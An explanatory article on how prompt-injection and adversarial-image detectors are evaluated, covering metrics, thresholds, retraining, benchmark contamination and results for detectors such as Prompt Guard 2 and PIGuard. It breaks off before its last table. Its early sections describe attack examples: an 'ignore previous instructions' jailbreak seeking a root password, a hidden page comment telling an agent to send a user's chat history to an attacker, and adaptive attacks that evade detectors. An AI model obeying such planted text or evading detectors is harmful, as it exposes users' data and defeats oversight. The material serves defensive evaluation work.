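# Evaluating adversarial detectors: released models, retrained models and results for each attack

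## What is an adversarial detector, and how is it scored?

An adversarial detector is a classifier that labels an input to an AI system as an attack or as benign, either before or while the system processes it. The system may be an image classifier, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that can call tools such as an email search or a web browser). The surrounding software lets unflagged inputs through. When the detector flags an input, the software usually drops it, or stops the task and asks a human.

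One way to deal with hostile inputs is to build a system that behaves correctly even when an attack reaches it. A more modest way is to detect them. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of image detectors, separate the two by goal: a defence should give an attacked image the same class as the clean original, whereas a detector only has to tell attacked images from clean ones. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against planted instructions, similarly divides defences into prevention and detection. Detectors are appealing partly because they are easy to add. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a comparison of fifteen published detectors, points out that adding one requires no change to the agent or its model.

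### What the attacks look like

The older literature is mostly about perturbed images. An attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary picture, so that it looks much the same to a person but the classifier gives it a different label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example for a natural image x, which a classifier C labels l, as an image x′ that is close to x but for which C(x′) ≠ l. "Close" can mean a small Euclidean distance between the pixel values, or a limit on how much any single pixel changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes a well-known case in which a vision system classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

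Many methods can find such a perturbation. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps from a random starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. The images produced by one method make up one attack family.

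An attack on a language model is text. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to override the safety rules trained into the model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, consider itself in developer mode, and print the root password of a production database.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't talk to the model but plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve later, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that reads a review site. Without the user doing or seeing anything unusual, a hidden comment on the page tells the agent to forget its task, summarise the user's chat history and send the summary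 to an address that the attacker controls.

These categories overlap in practice. An injection hidden in a web page often uses the wording of a jailbreak ("ignore previous instructions"), and some authors use the term "indirect jailbreak". Two benchmarks labelled "prompt injections" can contain rather different text.

### From score to decision

A detector typically assigns an input a numerical score before giving a verdict. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for its detector of text attacks, reports a score of 0.001 for the greeting "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and explain an unsafe action.

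The software flags any input that scores above a threshold. The native threshold is the one the detector's makers set, and it is 0.5 for the detectors in Liu's comparison. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Meta advises splitting longer text into segments. Liu did this and kept the highest segment score.

A detector's score can be extreme and still be wrong. PIGuard, another small text detector, gives the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's output that reports only that a password has changed.

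An evaluator can also replace the native threshold with a recalibrated threshold, chosen so that a stated share of benign inputs sets off a false alarm. To find it, the evaluator runs the detector on benign inputs, sorts their scores, and places the threshold so that only that share lies above it. With 1,000 benign inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold goes between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores. The evaluator then applies the same threshold to the attacks.

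The target differs from paper to paper. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets it at 2% and fixes the cut-off on a separate set of clean images. *Learning to Verify* (2026), also about images, allows 5%. Liu uses 1% and picks the cut-off on the same benign inputs used for the test. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because anyone deploying one has to choose the cut-off in advance.

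### Counting the errors

Each of the detector's decisions has four possible outcomes. For example, a detector might flag 10 of the 1,000 benign inputs and 120 of the 200 attacks in a test set.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 120 true positives (TP) | 80 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Benign inputs | 10 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

The basic metrics are ratios of these counts, and *RAID* (2020), a paper on an image detector, defines them in the standard way:

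- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 10 / 1,000 = 1%
- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 120 / 200 = 60%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all inputs = 1,110 / 1,200 = 92.5%

The 92.5% accuracy is high for a detector that misses two attacks in five because accuracy averages the detector's success on benign inputs and on attacks, weighted by how many of each the test set holds. Here five inputs in six are benign, so accuracy is 5/6 × 99% + 1/6 × 60%. A detector that flagged nothing would stop no attacks but still score 1,000 / 1,200, or 83.3%. Accuracy can also be misleading when attacks outnumber benign inputs. Liu's test set from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code, has 1,200 benign inputs and 2,435 attacks, so a detector that flagged every input would be 67% accurate.

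The detection rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from attacks, but it means little without the FPR. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and found that catching 70% of the attacks meant raising a false alarm on 40% of the clean images. Some papers also report precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, which is 120 / 130, or about 92%, in the example. Like accuracy, precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set.

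The detection rate is also called the true-positive rate (TPR), recall, or sometimes the true-detection rate. These terms normally mean the same thing, but some papers, including the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, count only the attacks that fooled the protected model.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, works differently. Lower the threshold step by step from the top, plot the detection rate against the FPR at each step, and the points trace a curve. AUROC is the area beneath it. It also has a more intuitive reading, as the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input:

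AUROC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The example has 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the share of them that the detector puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can't be calculated from the table above, which records the detector's decisions but not its scores. Because AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds, a detector with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at the threshold in use.

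### How evaluators set up the test

Readers can't interpret these metrics without knowing which version of the detector produced them. Liu's comparison uses released detectors, each run with its published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the context length and input format that its makers document. The results describe the performance someone would get by downloading a detector and running it unchanged.

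The alternative is to retrain the detector, fitting the weights again, or only the final classifier, on some of the benchmark's attacks and testing on the rest. *NeuroTrace* (2026), for example, introduces an image detector and fits it to benchmark attacks. In one protocol, the training set for each attack family on CIFAR-10 has 800 benign and 800 adversarial examples, and the test set has another 200 of each from the same family. In another, a single detector is trained on a mixture of families and tested on each one separately. *NeuroTrace* avoids calling that second result "attack-agnostic", since every family in the test also appeared in training. Retraining is legitimate, and Meta itself recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on data from the application it will protect, but the resulting score measures something different from the off-the-shelf score.

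A detector's overall detection rate also depends on the attack mix, which is the set of attack families in a benchmark and the share of items each one supplies. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates for thirteen image attacks, and one rival detector in its comparison catches 95.3% of the PGD images and 59.9% of the Carlini–Wagner images. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the two, that detector's overall rate would be 77.6%. With nine PGD images for every Carlini–Wagner image, it would be 91.8%.

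Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Static attacks are fixed in advance, usually because they come from a public benchmark. Adaptive attacks are designed to evade a particular detector. Carlini and Wagner ran both kinds against a detector trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The detector caught 98.5% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When they aimed the same attack at the network with the detector built in, every attempt succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. Liu tested only static attacks and therefore treats the resulting detection rates as upper bounds.

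### Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and probes

Two small text classifiers appear repeatedly in the recent evidence. Both build on DeBERTa, a family of language models from Microsoft, and use little enough compute to run on every piece of text an agent reads.

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M. These figures count only the backbone's parameters; Liu lists the full sizes as 279 and 71 million. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the training data combine benign web text and user prompts with known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic attacks, and attacks that testers found against earlier versions. The model labels text as benign or malicious. Meta counts text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would work or do harm. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might lead a model to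 follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. A benchmark full of politely worded planted requests therefore tests Prompt Guard 2 partly on a category that Meta chose to leave out.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of the same name, with 184 million parameters, that aims to reduce the false alarms detectors tend to raise over trigger words. Some detectors, for example, flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning just because it contains the word "ignore". Li, Liu and colleagues call this problem over-defence, and they built a test set for it, NotInject, from 339 harmless sentences that contain such words.

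Li and Liu (2024) explain the remedy in the preprint, *InjecGuard*, which uses the model's earlier name. After a first round of training, they fed the model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 benign samples using the flagged tokens and added these to the training data, which already held 61,089 benign inputs and 15,666 injections. Liu found that PIGuard and InjecGuard return identical scores on every input tried, and counts them as one detector.

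A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer, as input instead of the text. In the simplest form, its score is σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are values fitted on labelled attacks and benign inputs, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Image researchers tried the same idea earlier with the *RAID* detector, which uses differences in neuron activations between clean and attacked images. For text, Liu cites recent probes that Fomin trained on 18 datasets. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so protecting a different model generally means training a new probe.

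## What does a released detector's benchmark score measure?

A released detector's benchmark score depends on its weights, its native threshold, its maximum input length and sometimes a template that the text has to go into. In an as-released test, the evaluator leaves all of these as the makers set them, so the score measures how well the detector works as downloaded on inputs like the benchmark's, not how well it could work after further training.

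### What the evaluator holds fixed

Model cards specify some of these choices more clearly than others. The sample code on Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 picks the label with the higher score, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 because there are two labels. Li and colleagues publish similar code for PIGuard, which doesn't specify a threshold. It also truncates long inputs, so an injection near the end of a long web page never reaches the model.

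Splitting the page into segments would let PIGuard process all of it. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guard models trained on short texts, found that splitting long inputs helps to restore detection. But an evaluator who adds splitting to PIGuard is no longer testing the version people download. Splitting can also cause more false alarms on long benign documents if the highest segment score decides the verdict, because any one segment can trigger an alarm.

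The input template can matter even more. Sheltron, a small detector built for agents, accepts a special token that marks where a text came from. In one of Liu's tests, Sheltron flagged 85.6% of the benign tool outputs with the generic token "other" and 4.4% with the token for tool results, using the same weights and threshold. Following a model card exactly can also cause problems. The procedure on the card for Prismor, another detector, truncates the whole chat prompt at 512 tokens, which on long inputs cuts off the part of the template that cues the model to answer. Liu instead shortened only the text and kept the template intact.

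In larger comparisons, evaluators write an adapter for each detector. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 35 guard models this way in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Each adapter reproduces a model's published prompt format, its generation settings and the rules for reading its verdict. They warn that an unexpectedly low score for a competitor may reflect the adapter or the benchmark as well as the model.

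Their own model's score changed with the test software. On 945 Russian chatbot replies, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) was 0.756 in one of their two test programs and 0.671 in the other. The whole gap comes from fifteen extra false alarms and one extra miss. Because only 6.5% of the replies are harmful, a few extra false alarms lower precision a lot.

Mozilla.ai maintains an open-source library for running guard models. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they use the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

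### PIGuard's success on BIPIA

Mozilla.ai also compared off-the-shelf prompt-injection detectors, as a team might when choosing one, in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025). It tested them on BIPIA's emails and tables, and took its benign examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts. PIGuard caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was a strong guardrail against indirect injection and still let benign prompts through.

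The second half of that conclusion is doubtful even on Mozilla.ai's own figures. The email test had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 benign prompts. PIGuard detected 96% of the attacks with 79% precision, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts. The table results imply nearly the same rate.

Li and Liu had reported a much lower detection rate for their own model, 68.3% on the BIPIA attacks they used. Each group built its own sample from BIPIA, so scores reported on the benchmark may not come from the same test.

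WildGuardMix prompts don't resemble tool outputs, so the false alarms in this comparison are weak evidence of how often a detector would raise them inside an agent.

### Building a test from tool calls

Liu therefore tested detectors on the text that an agent's detector would screen. Most of it is serialised tool output, meaning records, lists and confirmations written in a format such as YAML or JSON. The text came from two benchmarks of simulated agents. AgentDojo sets tasks in an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack chat, and marks places where an attacker could plant text. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents at a retailer and an airline.

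AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu's replay runs those calls without a language model and records what the tools return. The data contains no planted attacks at this stage, so every output is benign and needs no hand labeling. The outputs also don't depend on any particular agent's behavior. The replay yields 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

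To obtain attacks, Liu filled every AgentDojo injection point with one of the benchmark's attack templates, reran the same calls and compared each output with its clean counterpart. Outputs that differ contain an injection, and the rest are benign.

The first labelling method searched the outputs for the attack's text. It failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long passages when it writes YAML, so the search missed every output carrying one multi-line attack and labelled them all benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have had a higher false-positive rate.

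τ-bench has no injection points, so Liu created one in the names of products in the retailer's catalogue, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. The attacks placed there come from InjecAgent, a separate benchmark with 62 attack instructions, and they produce 584 injected outputs. The BIPIA test follows that benchmark's own rules, with attacks inserted at the start, middle or end of each benign text. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and the main results use only the test half.

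The fifteen detectors include the most downloaded ones on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and several released in 2026 for use with agents. Liu reports false alarms at the native threshold, which tests the detectors exactly as released. The main detection rates instead use a threshold recalibrated to a 1% false positive rate on each benchmark, because an agent reads far more benign outputs than attacks.

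### Detection ranks hardly transfer

In the table, all figures are percentages. The first three columns use the native threshold and the last three use the 1% FPR threshold.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Benign τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
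| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
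| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard is the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA, where it catches 95.1% of the attacks. It catches 52.7% on τ-bench and 2.1% on AgentDojo. At its native threshold, it catches 73.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo but also flags 20.0% of the benign outputs. Some benign outputs score so high that a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through nearly all the attacks.

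Prompt Guard 2 also scores lower in outside tests than in its developer's own. Meta reports that the 86M model catches 97.5% of attacks at 1% FPR on a private benchmark of direct jailbreaks, built from datasets held out of training. In Liu's tests, it catches 69.4% on AgentDojo, 57.9% on τ-bench and 10.4% on BIPIA. These results don't contradict each other, because AgentDojo's templates address the model with explicit commands, much as a jailbreak does, whereas BIPIA's attacks are less like direct prompt injections.

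Liu uses Kendall's τ to compare the two benchmarks' full rankings of the 15 detectors, which form 105 pairs. With no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share whose order is reversed. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ is 0.01, with 53 pairs of detectors keeping their order and 52 reversing it. The better of two detectors on BIPIA is therefore about as likely as not to be the better one on AgentDojo. τ is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, where 67 of 105 pairs keep their order, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero. With only fifteen detectors, though, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, so these results are stronger evidence against relying on a benchmark rank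 than evidence that the ranks are unrelated.

The individual AgentDojo rates also deserve some caution. The test nominally has 585 benign outputs, but the counts imply that these are 195 unattacked outputs, each repeated for three attack templates. A 1% allowance is then about two distinct outputs, so one or two unusual scores can move the threshold a lot.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of the general language models that Liu tried as a judge. It read the user's request and a tool output, then answered whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, but the 95% interval is wide, from 27% to 75%, because a few benign outputs had high scores. PIGuard's interval on the same test is 0% to 4.4%, so it clearly did poorly. All the detection rates are also somewhat inflated, because the attacks are static and the thresholds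 were set using the test's own benign outputs.

### False alarms and blocked tasks

False-positive behaviour carries over much better from one benchmark to another. Liu ranked the detectors by how often they flag benign tool outputs, and the AgentDojo and τ-bench rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, which means that roughly five in six pairs of detectors keep their order. The false-positive rates themselves are less stable. Prismor flags 6.5% of the benign outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while PIGuard flags 29.5% and 11.0%.

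A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the benign outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench.

False positives on individual outputs can add up over a task. AgentDojo's tasks have three or four tool outputs on average, and Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of them. With no attacker present, PIGuard flags 29.5% of outputs, which would block 59.8% of tasks (95% interval: 51% to 70%). This count may be somewhat pessimistic, since an agent could sometimes finish its work without a dropped confirmation message. But if the software stops to ask the user whenever the detector flags an output, it would interrupt about three tasks in five.

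These figures come from simulated agents with tidy, synthetic records, and format alone can change them. When Liu removed the YAML keys from AgentDojo's outputs and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. But at a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks. Real web pages and long documents are messier than either benchmark, so a team can't assume it will see the same rates in its own system. It can easily measure its false-positive rate without any attacks by running the detector on its agent's benign outputs.

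### What PIGuard had already seen

PIGuard's training data are public, so Liu could check whether they overlap with the benchmarks. Liu searched the data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each clean BIPIA text, ignoring differences in case and spacing.

PIGuard's training data overlaps heavily with BIPIA. It includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, some with planted attacks and some without. The training data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, 6 of the 50 code attacks and 31% of the clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half.

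PIGuard catches 95.1% of attacks in the main results, which use only attacks from the test half, and 97.9% when attacks from the training half are included. Liu attributes the small difference to the two halves coming from the same generator and to BIPIA inserting them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers. The exact attack strings in the test half are new to PIGuard, but almost everything else about the inputs resembles its training data. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice, and it gives a sound estimate of performance on more BIPIA data but only weak evidence of performance on other data.

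InjecAgent's attack instructions can be used to test whether seeing an attack string in training is enough to help a detector catch it in a new context. PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 instructions, but only in short prompts that pair the attack with a generic task. In the τ-bench test, the same instructions appear inside product names in tool outputs. PIGuard catches 52.1% of the outputs whose attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those whose attack it hadn't. This comparison shows no sign of a large benefit from having seen the attack, but with only nine unseen attacks, it could miss a small one.

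Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, and that it matters much less whether the attack strings also match. The main evidence is Horizon-Labs, whose makers publish the script that assembles its training set. The set includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. The audit of those five found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions, yet Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks.

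This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because Horizon-Labs also differs from PIGuard in size and reads up to 2,048 tokens where PIGuard reads 512. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it catches 95.2% of the attacks on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Isolating the effect of input format would require training the same model on the same attacks in different formats.

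Too little training data is public to audit the other thirteen detectors. Wolf Defender comes second on AgentDojo, and its model card reports an evaluation on data derived from AgentDojo's attacks. Without its training data, outsiders can't tell how much of its 73.8% score comes from exposure to the benchmark. The Llama judge is a partial control. It can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks, because its training data end in December 2023, six months before the benchmark came out.

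### Released does not mean untrained on the benchmark

An as-released protocol guarantees that the evaluator didn't train the detector on the benchmark, but the detector's makers may have done so before releasing it. PIGuard's BIPIA score is as-released, but it resembles the score of a detector trained on part of BIPIA and tested on the rest.

Li and Liu disclosed in an appendix that PIGuard's training sources included 558 benign and 558 malicious examples from BIPIA's training data. Later comparisons omitted this information. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes indirect injection as an out-of-distribution task for the detectors it tested and doesn't mention the overlap. Mozilla.ai's benchmark registry now has a field for warning that a detector's training data included a dataset. In the registry's PIGuard entry, the warning appears beside the score on NotInject,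 a set of harmless sentences with trigger words, but not beside either BIPIA score.

Evaluators can do better by reporting the overlap between test and training data next to the result, as Oblakov and colleagues do for their own model. It catches 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian prompt-injection set, and they state in a note to the same table that at least 27.1% of that set overlaps with the training data. They also report a 21.3% overlap for the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety benchmark, and flag a competing model whose training data partly come from that benchmark.

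Even a careful search gives only a lower bound on the overlap between the training and test data. Liu's audits find exact copies but miss paraphrases. Oblakov and colleagues compare texts only within the same language, although their English and Russian injection sets are translations of the same 4,417 items. Their search therefore can't detect an English test item whose Russian version was in the training data.

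## What changes when a detector is retrained on the benchmark's attacks?

PIGuard was trained on part of BIPIA before its release, and evaluators often retrain released detectors on a benchmark's attacks. "Retraining" can mean choosing a new threshold, refitting the small classifier at the end of the detector, or fine-tuning all of the detector's weights. These changes require different data and fix different faults.

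### Choosing a new threshold

Choosing a detector's threshold requires only benign inputs. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold for each of three released detectors at the 99th percentile of that detector's scores on ordinary prompts, then kept it fixed while testing the detector on other datasets.

The benign sample has to be fairly large, though. If a detector's true FPR is α, the chance that it lets n independent benign inputs through with no false alarms is (1 − α)ⁿ. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), a paper on controlling error rates, derives its minimum sample size from this best case. With α = 1%, the chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so an evaluator needs at least 299 benign inputs, with no false alarms among them, to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 1%. One false alarm raises the minimum to 473. Liu's AgentDojo test had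 only about 195 distinct benign outputs.

A new threshold helps when the detector ranks attacks above benign inputs but its current threshold doesn't separate them well. Prompt Guard 2 may have this problem on long documents. On a paper-reviewing task in *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, it caught essentially every attack but also flagged 75% of the benign inputs.

If a detector scores some benign inputs higher than attacks, no threshold can fully separate them, which is why PIGuard's detection rate on AgentDojo collapsed when Liu lowered the FPR to 1%. In Biswas's tests, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the dataset, and the average score of the missed attacks was never above about 0.01. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar limit for benign prompts that resemble attacks. For every detector tested, any threshold that kept the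 F1 score at 0.95 or higher also flagged more than 10% of such prompts from outside sources.

### Refitting the final classifier

Refitting a detector requires both labelled attacks and benign inputs, but often not many, because the final classifier has few weights. PIShield, for example, runs text through a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B and applies a probe to the last token's 4,096 activations at layer 13. Refitting it means estimating 4,097 numbers, one weight for each activation plus a constant.

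The number of examples needed depends on what the probe has to recognise. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. With 80 examples, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies were within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. Probes that detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many.

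The difference came mostly from how varied the examples had to be. For every concept, about 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation were typically enough to get half of the achievable gain on that kind. But there are several ways of failing to follow an instruction, and examples of one helped little with the others, so the training set had to include them all. Checkervarty didn't test injection probes, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many examples they need. When refitting an injection probe, covering every attack family probably matters more than the total number of examples.

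Refitting a detector can move attacks above benign inputs that used to outscore them, which a new threshold can't do. However, it can only use distinctions already present in the fixed activations. Those distinctions were usually present in the case studied in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), where the monitored model changed but the task stayed the same. Fine-tuning the model with small add-on weights lowered an existing probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. New probes trained on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

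Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It maps the updated activations back towards the original ones and leaves the old probe unchanged. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. If a probe has failed because its model changed, collecting new attacks may therefore be unnecessary.

### Fine-tuning all the weights

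Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the final classifier, so it can create distinctions that the released detector doesn't make. It takes labelled data and more computing power, but the dataset can be small if the attacks have a lot in common.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, both as released and after fine-tuning, on product descriptions that attackers had edited to make a shopping assistant recommend the products. The released model had F1 scores of 95.6% and 80.6% on two of the seven attack methods and below 6% on the other five. After fine-tuning on documents from 104 shopping queries, it scored at least 90% on all seven. The test data used different queries from the training data but the same attack methods, so these scores measure how well the fine-tuned model detects new examples of familiar attacks.

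F1 can't show how much of that improvement a new threshold alone would have achieved. The fine-tuned detector was also working at a looser setting, since it raised false alarms in this test and the released detector raised none. About 3% of the fine-tuned detector's flags were false on a balanced test set, and about 29% were false with nine clean documents for every attacked one.

Fine-tuning can lower a detector's false positive rate much more on one set of prompts than on another. *PIDS-Bench* added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to the training data of two detectors. One detector's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on hand-picked prompts of this type, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on difficult benign prompts from outside sources. The other's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the hand-picked prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the outside ones. Testing only on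 the hand-picked prompts would have overstated the improvement.

### A before-and-after test

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compared released and retrained detectors more fully. Its attacks are injections that take effect only if a condition is met after an agent first reads them. The detectors' original training didn't cover such injections.

The training set had 31,998 documents. Half were benign, a quarter contained conditional injections and a quarter contained ordinary ones. The benign text came from emails, Wikipedia, web pages and four collections of chatbot conversations. In an earlier version of the test, the attacks were isolated sentences of about 20 words and the benign documents had about 120, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly by length. Szczepaniak and colleagues fixed this by placing the attacks inside full documents.

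They fine-tuned all the weights of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, but refitted only PIShield's final classifier. The table gives the share of conditional injections each detector caught, with the false positive rate in brackets where it isn't 1%.

| Detector | Released, native threshold | Released, 1% FPR | Retrained, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 16.5% (FPR 0.08%) | 52.7% | 87.8% |
| PIGuard | 47.1% (FPR 1.35%) | 40.5% | 89.5% |
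| PIShield | 77.9% (FPR 48.0%) | 13.4% | 99.2% |

The native-threshold figures for PIGuard and PIShield come from a slightly larger test set that still includes attacks overlapping with the training data. This makes little difference here because the released detectors were not trained on that data.

For Prompt Guard 2, recalibrating the threshold improved detection about as much as fine-tuning did. Recalibration to a 1% FPR raised detection by 36.2 percentage points, from 16.5% to 52.7%, and fine-tuning added another 35.1 points at the same FPR. Recalibration also increased false alarms, from about 3 of the 3,998 benign test documents at the native threshold to about 40. Reporting only the initial 16.5% and the final 87.8% would wrongly attribute both gains to fine-tuning.

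Comparing the released and fine-tuned models at the same threshold of 0.5 would be unfair, because fine-tuning also shifts the scores. At that threshold, the fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 flags 4.7% of benign documents, nearly sixty times the released model's rate.

PIShield has the opposite problem. At its native threshold, the released probe catches 77.9% of the attacks but also flags almost half of the benign documents. Much of the gain from refitting came from removing these false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR fell from 48.0% to 1.0%. The AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.9996, so refitting improved how the probe ranks attacks relative to benign documents, which changing the threshold could not have done.

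Fine-tuning also increased false positives on benign Wikipedia documents, which the overall results don't show. At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of these documents and the fine-tuned PIGuard flagged 39.2%, whereas neither had flagged any before fine-tuning. The refitted PIShield flagged only 0.3%.

Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate on Wikipedia text rose during training, from zero after one pass through the data to 31.1% after two and 47.2% after three. F1 on the whole test set also rose slightly, so choosing the version with the best F1 would mean choosing the one with the highest Wikipedia false positive rate. The first version avoided these false positives, but it caught only 32.8% of the conditional injections placed in Wikipedia text, compared with 76.4% for the last.

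Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the cause is fine-tuning a whole text classifier, since PIShield, a probe with 4,097 trained weights, avoided the problem on the same data. This is possible, but PIShield also gets its features from a much larger language model, which could explain the result instead. Separating the two explanations would require fitting only a final classifier on Prompt Guard 2's or PIGuard's own fixed features.

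### Results on live agent traffic

The researchers also tested the detectors on tool outputs from a Llama-3.3-70B agent in AgentDojo. They first recorded the agent's runs with no defence, in which it carried out 34.3% of the conditional attacks. They applied each detector to the recorded outputs and counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any output in that run. This method can show how many attacks would still succeed, but not how many legitimate tasks the detector would interrupt.

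The thresholds were again meant to give a 1% FPR, this time on tool outputs. The table shows the share of conditional attacks that still succeeded, so lower is better.

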